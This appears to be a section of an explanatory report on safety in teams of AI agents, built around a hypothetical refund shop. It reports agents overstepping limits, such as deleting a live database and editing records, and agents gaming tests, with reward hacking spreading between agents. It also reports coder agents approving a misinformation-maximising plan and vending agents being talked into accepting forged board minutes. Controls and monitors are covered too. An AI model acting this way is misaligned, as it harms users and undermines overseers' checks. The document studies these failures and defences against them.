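They trace much of the problem to how managers divided the work. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, usually did not. On the recommender, single agents mostly combined an AI model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational keywords, but teams almost always left the safeguards out. If the manager doesn't assign anyone to build a filter, every coder can finish its part correctly and the program will still recommend misinformation. This may be why testing and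 fixing explain so little of the recommender gap in the later study.

When an agent did raise a concern, the others often ignored it. Some consulting agents ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the senders. In one recommender run, a coder asked another coder to approve a plan it had devised to maximise misinformation. The second coder had written a more balanced method, but it approved the plan without mentioning that the two conflicted.

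Shen and colleagues also tested a newer model, Opus 4.5. The sepsis gap fell from 15 points to less than one, while the recommender gap stayed at 14. In the later study, however, Opus 4.6 had a sepsis gap of 35 points. The change of model may not fully explain this increase, because the two studies organised their teams differently.

### Chats, reviews and a safety lead

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of bringing the teams back to the level of a single agent. In one, the manager and coders could use a group chat to discuss how their parts fitted together. In another, a coder could not finish its part until a reviewer approved it. The reviewers were either eight extra agents, the other coders or the manager, and each arrangement was tested with and without an instruction to consider the safety of the whole program. None of these six versions of review reliably closed the gap.

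That is a poor result for a safeguard many companies would try first. A reviewer that sees one part at a time can easily approve eight parts of an unsafe program because each is sound on its own, and it may also overlook the same problems as the coder. In the agent teams Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

The researchers also varied who was responsible for safety. In one version, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and could fix any part of it. In another, coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, which decided what to do. Neither arrangement worked reliably. In a third, the manager made one coder the *safety lead*, which had to ensure that the finished program met the safety goal and could change any file. Separately, the researchers had the manager write a *safety specification*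 describing what the whole system had to achieve, and give it to every coder before work began.

The table shows how many points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
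| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and the specification together worked best on both tasks. But on the recommender they recovered only about two thirds of the gap, and with Opus 4.6 the team remained 8 points behind the single agent. The lead alone made almost no difference there.

The two remedies seem to work differently. On sepsis, teams with a lead tested more and fixed more. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested or found harm, but it appears to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the work.

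Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that a team needs both awareness of the safety goal and the authority to pursue it. A coder that has read the specification may know that the program must catch 95% of cases, but changing another coder's file is still outside its job. A lead can change every file, but it may not know what the finished program must achieve if the manager left that out when splitting up the work. Giving all eight coders that authority didn't help much, as diffusion of responsibility would predict, since each could leave the final test to the other seven.

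In the shop, the specification could prohibit refunds more than 30 days after the courier's own delivery date. The goodwill agent would then recognise that a refund paid before the recorded delivery suggests the recorded date is wrong, and it would know which agent to tell. The lead would be responsible for comparing refunds with the courier's data even without a report.

A higher safety score is not always a better result. With Mythos Preview, the team with a lead and a specification caught about 25 percentage points more sepsis cases than the ordinary single agent, but a program can catch every case by treating everybody, at $4,000 each. Similarly, a shop's safety lead could prevent every wrong refund by refusing all refunds.

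The remedies also worked on consulting proposals, at least with Opus 4.1. The researchers added an ethics lead with authority over the team but outside its chain of command. The lead alone raised the proposals' ethics scores above the single agent's, and adding a specification raised them further. For most of the other models, the gap between the team's scores and the single agent's was smaller to begin with.

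### How far the results apply to a business

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Shen and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini and found no general gap in GPT-4.1 because it scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and none in GPT-5-mini because it often failed to send its emails in the right format. These results don't show that teams of current GPT models are safe.

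Every main task also included a conflict between safety and business goals. For example, a team that caught fewer sepsis cases usually spent less money, which it had also been asked to do. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one because it resembles that of a well-informed and well-meaning decision-maker. That standard is reasonable, but it means the gap is partly a difference in priorities. The shop's wrong dates involve no such conflict, because they benefit nobody except a few customers. Agents might report an obvious mistake like this more readily than a questionable compromise.

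The teams cooperated to build something new and did not change live business records. They had no person to report problems to, so the study measured whether agents fixed harm, not whether they told anyone about it. An agent that ignores a dangerous flaw in a colleague's program would probably also ignore a strange date in a colleague's record, but these experiments did not test that.

A company also can't appoint a lead over agents it doesn't control, such as those that customers send to argue for refunds. Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems that arise on their own may have no team lead.

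### The case for staying within one's task

An agent that ignores a problem outside its task may be doing what its developer wants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, recommends staying within bounds and controlling side effects to limit the damage from mistakes. Srinivasan and colleagues also accept that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, and that agents that take the initiative can cause harm themselves.

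In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding products 500 harmless requests and recorded how often the agents did something outside the request. When asked to tidy a messy folder, three of the four products deleted a file containing the only copy of the passwords for a live system. When the researchers removed a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code's rate of actions outside the request rose from 0% to 17.1%. They also mention real losses. For example, a Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and a Cursor agent erased a company's live database and its backup in 2026.

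An agent can respect the limits of its task and still tell somebody about a problem, because reporting it does not require changing anything. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the product that asks before continuing went beyond the request in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. The objection is convincing when the alternative is for every agent to repair whatever looks wrong. If the goodwill agent tried to correct the dates itself, it might misread them in a new way or start another conflict with the records agent.

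However, a duty to report is not enough by itself. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, requiring coders to take safety concerns to the manager did not reliably close the gap, and an agent can't report a harm it never looked for. A safety lead avoids this problem because its task is to check the whole system, so no agent has to exceed its own task.

The risk then shifts to the lead's permissions. Srinivasan and colleagues let their lead change any file. In the shop, such a lead could both edit delivery dates and pay refunds. A more limited lead could read every record and pause payments, but would have to leave corrections to the records agent. That seems the better design for a shop, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the lead's success depended on its ability to make repairs itself.

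## When one agent approves another's work

The shop's reviewer agent approved both the $135 paid back on a $120 coffee grinder and the late refund for the lamp. It could have caught the grinder overpayment by adding up two payments in the reports it had read, but it could not have caught the late refund because none of those reports showed when the lamp arrived. How well a reviewer agent protects against errors therefore depends on what information it can see as well as how often it recognises the errors that information reveals.

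### What the reviewer agent reads

A reviewer agent may receive another agent's report, the finished output (here, the order as it now stands) or access to the underlying records. The table shows what each would reveal about two wrong refunds: the cracked kettle, which the shop refunded twice, and the lamp, whose delivery date the records agent changed from 1 March to 28 March.

| What the reviewer agent reads | Kettle refunded twice | Lamp refunded late |
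|---|---|---|
| Refund agent's report | One payment of $120, nothing wrong | 23 days since delivery, nothing wrong |
| Every agent's report | Two payments of $120 | A date that moved after a complaint |
| The order as it stands | $120 refunded, nothing wrong | Delivered 28 March, nothing wrong |
| Records from outside the shop | Two payments at the bank | The courier's evidence of the real date |

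The refund agent would have written the same report about a lamp that really arrived on 28 March. A reviewer that reads only this report can't tell the two cases apart, even if it uses a better model, so if it approves the honest refund it will approve the other one too. If it reads every agent's report, it learns that the date changed after a refusal, which is a reason to look further, but it still needs the courier's evidence to decide.

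Agents can review code better when they have wider access to it. OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, compared a reviewer that saw only the changed lines of a program with one that could read the whole codebase and run it. The second caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week experiment in which research agents reviewed one another's studies. He likewise concludes that they were reliable checkers when they ran the code.

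Some actions never reach the reviewer. In OpenAI's coding product, Codex, a separate agent can approve or refuse actions, but only those that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area where the working agent can act freely. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. Skipping review inside the sandbox saves a lot of work and is reasonable when the sandbox limits the damage. But if the shop reviewed payments and not edits to orders, the reviewer would never see the edit that made the lamp's refund wrong.

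### How many errors get through

Suppose the shop's agents get 100 of every 1,000 orders wrong. If the reviewer agent misses 20% of those errors, 20 wrong orders get through, or 2% of all orders. If it misses 80%, then 80 get through, or 8%.

A reviewer that misses 20% of a random selection of errors can miss 80% of the refund agent's errors. The 20% rate applies to the refund agent's errors only if the two agents' mistakes are independent, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to miss an error because the refund agent made it. This is doubtful if both agents run on the same model, because the model has already failed to notice those errors once. If three quarters of the refund agent's errors come from blind spots that the reviewer shares, the reviewer misses all of those and 20% of the rest, so its miss rate is 75% + (20% × 25%) = 80%.

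Shared blind spots also weaken the obvious remedy, which is to add more reviewers.

| Number of reviewer agents | Wrong orders that get through, if misses are independent | Wrong orders that get through, if all share three quarters of the blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 2% | 8% |
| Two | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Three | 0.08% | 7.52% |

In the last column, the rate never falls below 7.5%, however many reviewers are added. Real blind spots are less absolute, because a model sometimes notices on a second look what it missed on the first. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much models' errors overlap.

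### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

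This kind of agreement is a problem when a reviewer works out its own answer and compares it with the other agent's, because the reviewer will approve a wrong answer that matches its own. If it had reached a different wrong answer, it would at least have objected.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The models, from seven developers, judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. The average correlation here was 0.391. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single model did about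 as well as the panel on one set of sentences and better on two others.

Kohli chose many sentences that people disagree about, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the one most of 100 people gave. A refund cap leaves less room for opinion, so a panel might do better at the shop.

A newer study, *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026), found a similar pattern on a more realistic task. It compared panels of up to eight AI reviewers with the human reviewers of 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Eight AI reviewers scored the papers only as well as two or three people. Together they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people raised, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Mueller tested six remedies, including a more varied mix of models, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

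Copies of a single model can be even more alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments from August 2026, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents managing jobs on a system with limited capacity all flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they have different histories and won't all run on Claude. The shop's reviewer agent also has different instructions from its refund agent, which should make their mistakes somewhat less similar.

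### Does a reviewer from another model family help?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that checking usually helps. They had 37 models solve problems and check solutions from themselves, related models and unrelated models. They measured the benefit as the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the share that were correct before checking. In the shop's case, a reviewer that never refused a correct order but missed 20% of errors would raise the share of accepted orders that are correct from 90% to 97.8%, a gain of 7.8 points. If it missed 80% of errors, the gain would be 1.8 points.

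Checkers gained most when checking solutions from other model families and least when checking their own. They were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what they would have written. Stronger models were better at checking other families' work but not their own. All the models gained more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions of fact, which people and models often can't check without already knowing the answer. A reviewer can easily check the refund cap with arithmetic, but it has to look up the date a lamp arrived.

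Lu and colleagues used freely downloadable models that are well behind today's best. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested stronger models on material closer to office work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. These were among the better results for each pairing. Across all runs, the mixed pairs found 45% to 57% and the Opus pairs 30% to 43%.

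But GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found only slightly fewer errors than the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. A smaller outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Opus did when reviewing its own work. Song scored the reviews with an automatic matching program and did not check the matches by hand, so the percentages are rough.

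A company should therefore choose an outside reviewer that is at least as capable as the agent it reviews. Many don't use an outside reviewer. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 code changes that agents had written and AI had reviewed. Only 45,269 (18%) had a review from a different product, and even different products may run on the same model.

### An AI shopkeeper with an AI boss

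The closest real counterpart to the refund shop is a small vending business in Anthropic's offices. An agent called Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It gave away too much in the first phase, so Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, for the second. Seymour Cash set sales targets and decided on financial requests.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than 100, so it must have approved more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Each refund or credit cost the business an item's full price, whereas a discount costs only part of it.

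The approval rate does not prove that the manager was too soft, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. The rise in refunds is stronger evidence that it failed, because it was supposed to stop the business giving money away and customers were now getting money through refunds instead. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money in spite of the manager. It blames the problem on both agents running on the same model and sharing many blind spots. For example, both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it.

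A fixed procedure seems to have helped more. Before quoting a price or delivery time, Claudius had to check both with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic was also upgrading the model and the tools at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the procedure.

Anthropic then lent the system to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where nearly 70 journalists tried to get free goods out of it. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how one of them produced forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the manager's powers and told the business to stop making a profit. Claudius warned the manager that the minutes looked fabricated, and the manager decided to accept nothing until a board member confirmed that the meeting had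 taken place. The two agents kept discussing it, and the manager then accepted the minutes and everything in the machine became free.

Both agents had spotted the forgery, so better fraud detection would not have helped. They then talked themselves out of a correct decision that nothing in the system enforced. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that the long conversation history had made it harder for Claudius to keep track of its goals. Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal that this version of the model had fewer safeguards than the public one. A shop that pays out cash through agents should expect some customers to forge documents, even if most wouldn't do so for a snack.

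### When only one agent knows the decisive fact

The vending agents trusted a stranger too much, but agents can also give too little weight to what a colleague knows. Suppose four agents vote on whether to refund the lamp. All four know that the order shows 28 March and that the customer has been polite and loyal. Only one knows that the courier photographed the lamp on her doorstep on 1 March. The group will decide correctly only if that agent realises the photo matters and mentions it, and the others then change their minds.

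Anthropic tested groups of four agents on what psychologists call a *hidden profile*. Each group had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The information given to all four agents favoured the worse option, while the facts showing that the other was better were divided among them. The experimenters ran 400 discussions per model.

| Who decided | How often they chose the better option |
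|---|---|
| Four agents running Mythos 5 | About 85% |
| Four agents running any other model tested | 17% to 36% |
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |

Random guessing would have been right half the time, so the groups did worse than chance with every model except Mythos 5. The models could solve the problem, as the last row shows, but the groups failed to combine their facts. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues also observed agents conforming to a group, and concluded that existing safeguards on individual agents are not enough to prevent this.

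Telling agents to trust each other more could make them more likely to accept false reports. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Mythos 5 did well in both tests, so more capable models may be better at balancing trust and doubt. For the shop, the simpler solution is to give one reviewer agent all the facts instead of asking several agents with different facts to agree.

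### What other agents learn from an approval

So far we have assumed that the agents get 10% of orders wrong whatever the reviewer does. But Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that one wrong approval can raise the error rate of every agent that sees it.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring a program to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted it as cheating when an agent tailored its program to pass the faulty test. Some agents worked alone, while others could open a shared file of their teammates' programs. An automatic check had marked each program in the file as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it did not.

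Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The approval itself made agents more likely to copy the cheat. When Vaid added a line to the file saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

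Even a good reviewer did not solve the problem. In one experiment, a reviewer agent read the programs and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, where other agents could still learn from them how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) then cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the file would help, and removing it seems a sensible precaution in the meantime.

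Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. Nothing was marked as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. A warning has to arrive before the cheat is approved. In a separate team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unmarked, but 82% did if the file already showed it as accepted.

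The shop's records agent might look up how it handled earlier complaints and find one, marked "approved", that it had closed by changing a date. If such precedents raised the share of wrong orders from 10% to 30%, and the reviewer missed 20% of errors, the share of all orders that were wrong but still approved would rise from 2% to 6%.

That is a guess, because the experiments covered only programming problems that no honest program could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. By contrast, an agent can easily answer most refund requests honestly. The cheating also stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Behavior depends heavily on the model too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

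### Evidence that agent reviewers catch errors

The best evidence for agent review comes from cases where the error is visible in what the reviewer reads. Anthropic's automated check on its coding agent blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved the actions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two modes themselves, so they may have been doing different kinds of work in each, but the automated check did better here too, as in the experiment. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer of actions outside the sandbox refused the action in 90.3% of invented cases where an agent went too far.

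A reviewer can be useful even when it runs on the same model as the agent it reviews. OpenAI's code reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by its coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less time to think, the share of known bugs it caught fell faster in the agent's code than in people's, which may be a sign that the reviewer and the agent share a weakness.

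AI reviewers are also improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors AI models could find in research papers that evaluate government policies. The best models found about 30% at the start of 2025 and 99% in July 2026. If the shop's reviewer caught 99% of errors, only 0.1% of the shop's orders would be wrong.

These reviewers had an easier job than the shop's in one important respect, because the error was in the command, code or paper they were reviewing. None of the six versions of review reliably helped the teams that wrote sepsis and news programs, where the harm often showed only in the finished program. Nobody seems to have measured how often a reviewer agent notices that another agent has changed a record a payment depends on.

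The shop could measure how often the reviewer misses its agents' mistakes by collecting orders that the agents got wrong and people later caught, then having the reviewer check them again. Invented errors would be easier to collect, but they would give the miss rate for mistakes that are independent of the reviewer's own, which may be far lower than the rate for the agents' real mistakes.

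## Permissions and rules that hold across all agents

The shop could make the late refund for the lamp impossible, so that no reviewer agent has to notice it. Each agent in the lamp case stayed within its own limits, so the shop would have to limit what its agents can do together.

### Why limiting each agent separately is not enough

Most advice on permissions starts from *least privilege*. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends that every program and user have only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine afterwards. The shop already follows the principle fairly well, since its records agent can't pay anyone and its refund agent can't edit dates. But together the two agents could still make the late refund, which required both editing a date and paying a customer.

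Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this. Let cl(*A*) be everything that an agent with the set of abilities *A* can reach. If *u* is the ability to change delivery dates, *v* the ability to pay refunds and *f* the late refund, then:

- cl({*u*}) = {*u*}
- cl({*v*}) = {*v*}
- cl({*u*, *v*}) = {*u*, *v*, *f*}

Neither agent can reach *f* alone, but the pair can. Spera calls {*u*, *v*} a minimal unsafe set because it leads to a forbidden result, but would not if either member were removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined abilities include such a set. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about dangerous combinations for decades.

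By this test, the shop is unsafe as long as it can both correct dates and pay refunds. It needs to do both, so it has to control how the two actions combine, for example by refusing a refund that depends on an unconfirmed date correction.

The shop can check what its agents could do together by asking what a single agent with every permission could do. It then doesn't need to examine every possible group, of which there are 31 with five agents and 1,023 with ten. According to Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a group can reach whatever one agent with all the group's permissions could reach, unless the rules depend on who acts. They add that such rules raise the number of agents needed for a violation but don't rule it out.

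*Deny Without Disabling* compared checking agents' contributions separately with checking them together. Several agents each supplied part of a protected record, and a program decided whether the assembled record could be released. The program let through 413 of 480 forbidden releases when it checked each part separately, and none when it checked the parts together. It allowed 459 of 480 permitted releases either way. The test used parts chosen to pass the separate check, so the result doesn't show how often forbidden releases would get through that check in practice. When agents wrote their own messages from the parts they had received, they assembled a forbidden record in only 3 of 60 cases.

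### Separation of duties and certified procedures

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended locks that need two keys, like those on a bank's safe-deposit boxes. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Accountants apply the same idea, called *separation of duties*, by dividing a sensitive operation so that no single party can complete it.

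The computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson built a security model around this practice in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Its main rules are:

- Users cannot change protected data directly. They can only run certified procedures, which are programs that somebody has checked to make sure they turn valid data into valid data.
- Each user may run only certain procedures on certain data, and the company divides these rights so that nobody can complete a sensitive operation alone.
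- Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.
- A procedure that takes in outside information, such as a customer's message, must either turn it into valid data or reject it.

Under this model, the records agent would lose its general permission to write delivery dates. It could only run a procedure that takes an order number, fetches the courier's record for the parcel and copies the date from it. A complaint could prompt the agent to run the procedure but could not supply the date. For the lamp, the procedure would find 1 March and leave the date unchanged.

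Separation of duties can be fixed or can depend on the history of each case. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, explains the difference with a cheque. One clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and another clerk issues the cheque. Under fixed separation, some clerks only prepare vouchers and others only issue cheques. Under history-dependent separation, any clerk can do either job, but not both for the same voucher. Sandhu's system enforces this by recording on each voucher who has handled it. Nash and Poland described a commercial product that already enforced this kind of policy for financial transactions.

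The shop's fixed separation between editing dates and paying refunds did not stop the lamp refund. Sandhu's history-dependent rule would not have stopped it either, because two different agents took the two steps. The shop needs a rule that covers the history of the data as well as who acted. For instance, it could refuse any payment that relies on a date changed after the customer's request. An order, like a voucher, has a short history, so the shop can keep all of it.

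### Four controls on the delivery date

The table applies four possible controls to the case of the edited date.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Honest refunds it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access by field: only the courier's feed can change the delivery date | Any date an agent might enter | Wrong dates from the courier, and changes to other fields such as the total returned | Those where the courier's date is too early, until the courier corrects it |
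| Original date: the refund rule uses the first date the courier sent, which nobody can change | Refunds that depend on a later edit, whoever made it | A first date that was too late | Those where the first date was too early, even after the courier corrects it |
| Pause after an edit: for seven days after a date changes, a person must approve any refund | A refund paid soon after an edit, like the lamp's | A refund paid on the eighth day | All those on orders with a recent correction |
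| Invariant in the payment code: no refund goes out unless the courier's current record puts delivery within 30 days of the request | Late refunds requested by any agent, however old the edit | A courier's record that is too late, and a credit of the same amount if the code checks only refunds | Those where the courier's record is too early, and all refunds while the courier's system is down |

Suppose the lamp really arrived on 28 March because the courier first left it at the wrong house. The pause works best here, because a person can look at the evidence and pay the customer that day. Under the original-date rule, she would never get an automatic refund.

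The pause is unnecessary in other cases. The coffee grinder's buyer qualified for a refund both before and after the records agent corrected the delivery date, but the pause would still have delayed it. The shop can avoid this by checking eligibility with both dates and involving a person only if the results differ. If 40 of every 1,000 refund requests followed an edit, and the edit changed the result in 10 of them, a person would review 10 cases instead of 40.

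The best design for the shop probably combines this comparison with the invariant. The payment code counts the days from delivery to the refund request twice, once using the delivery date on the order and once using the date in the courier's current record. It pays at once if both counts are at most 30, refuses if both are more than 30, and otherwise sends the case to a person. For the lamp, the counts are 23 and 50, so a person decides. The code can then automatically refund a late request only if the courier's record is wrong.

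Ordinary code can do these subtractions, and a customer's arguments can't change the result. The payment code should also enforce the cap on refunds and credits. It must check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step, or two agents could pass the check at the same moment and together exceed the cap.

### Systems that check every tool call

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a system called FORGE that applies rules like these while agents work:

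1. FORGE records the messages, tool calls and results of all the agents, and notes which earlier events may have influenced each one.
2. When an agent attempts an action, FORGE holds it and collects the relevant facts, such as who is asking and which approvals came earlier.
3. A program compares these facts with a written set of rules. A rule that forbids the action overrides any rule that allows it.
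4. FORGE either releases the action or tells the agent why it refused, so that the agent can try something else.

In its online retail test, FORGE tracked each order's original payment method through later changes. The shop could track the courier's original date the same way.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* includes a test of its enforcement system, FORGE, in which several agents searched US drug labels for links between medicines and health problems. Agents needed a supervisor's approval before using the label database. Without FORGE they made 40 unauthorised searches in 15 trials, and with it they made none. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. With FORGE the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4, mainly because agents that had skipped the approval had to go back for it. FORGE ensured that an approval came before any search, but it did not check whether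 the approval was sensible.

Rules can also help a single agent finish its job. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline part of τ²-bench, where the agent's tools accept changes that the policy forbids. In 78% of failures, the final booking data was wrong although no tool had reported an error. Reddy and colleagues added four short programs that read the database before each change and blocked changes the policy forbade. The success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repetition gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test had fewer runs and was not repeated.

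These gains partly reflect how the benchmark defines success. A run fails if the final data is wrong, so a rule that stops a forbidden change can turn a failure into a success even if the customer gets nothing. Nearly all the improvement came from one of the four rules, which blocked ineligible cancellations and was correct in all 161 of its refusals. Another rule was correct in only 5% of its refusals.

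Checks may not help if they lack the relevant information. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations on the airline and retail parts of the same benchmark. Without checks, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and adding checks before each change did not significantly reduce this. In the cases Im traced, the checks refused valid requests because they relied on a summary of the evidence that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. Reddy and colleagues' programs may have done better because they read the database itself.

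*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divided planning, approval, execution and auditing among four parts of a system built around one agent. The share of dangerous commands that took effect fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. The approval rules and related checks brought the share down to 30.8%. A sandbox accounted for the rest of the drop by stopping some commands that the rules had let through.

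*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to intervene before an agent breaks a rule. The system learns from past runs how often one situation leads to another, and steps in when the estimated chance of staying safe falls too low. In tests with simulated household robots, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the robots still completed 80% of the tasks they completed without it. A stricter version reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the robots completed fewer tasks.

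| Test | Agents | Forbidden or unsafe actions | Effect on tasks | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, drug labels | Several | 40 → 0 | None, 15 of 15 correct | 7.9 seconds per trial |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, customer service | One | Measured through task success | Success 74.7% → 81.5% (airline), 86.3% → 87.4% (retail) | Under 1 millisecond for a typical check |
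| *Deny Without Disabling*, assembled records | Several | 413 → 0 of 480 | None, 459 of 480 allowed | |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline | One | 132 attempts refused in 250 runs | Success 29.6% → 42.0% | No extra model calls |
| Im, airline and retail | One | No significant fall from 11.1% | Some valid requests refused | |
| Jing, computer commands | One | 98.3% → 7.7% | 11.1% of harmless tasks refused | A few milliseconds for a routine check |
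| Wang and colleagues, household robots | One | Down 65% | 80% of completed tasks kept | Under 50 milliseconds |

Only two of these tests involved several agents, and neither included an agent editing a field that another agent's rule depended on. Kanchi's security-team experiment came closer to this, and its safeguards missed every overstated severity. There is strong evidence that code can block a forbidden action, but none of it covers a case like the lamp.

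### Paths that no rule foresees

People can't write a rule for every path. FORGE, for example, can't enforce a condition that its policy leaves out. ProbGuard can predict trouble along paths nobody listed, but an expert still has to define what counts as unsafe. Careful design can also miss gaps. Jing found four faults in his own system, all through tests rather than design review.

The objection is strongest against rules that forbid particular sequences, such as editing a date and then paying. It matters less for a rule in the payment code, because every path to a late refund ends in a payment. The shop then has to list only the ways money can leave, including refunds, credits and free replacements, which is a much shorter list than all the paths to them. A missing entry would still let money out.

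Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended refusing any action that no rule permits. A customer will soon complain if the shop forgets to permit a legitimate kind of refund, but nobody may notice if it forgets to forbid an illegitimate one. Some of the tested systems did the opposite. Reddy and colleagues let a change proceed if one of their checks crashed, and the program in *Deny Without Disabling* let a release proceed if it could not identify the record. This avoids blocking legitimate work, but a short delay to a payment usually does less harm than a wrong payment.

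### Exceptions that undo the rules

Strict rules also block ordinary work, which creates pressure to remove them. FORGE reports results on AgentDojo, a test in which documents and messages contain malicious instructions. Agents completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks with a simple defence, 62.5% when FORGE also checked where each action's details had come from, and 33.2% under a stricter policy that refused important actions once an agent had read untrusted text. Every refund request begins with a customer's message, which is untrusted text, so the stricter policy would stop the shop from paying refunds automatically.

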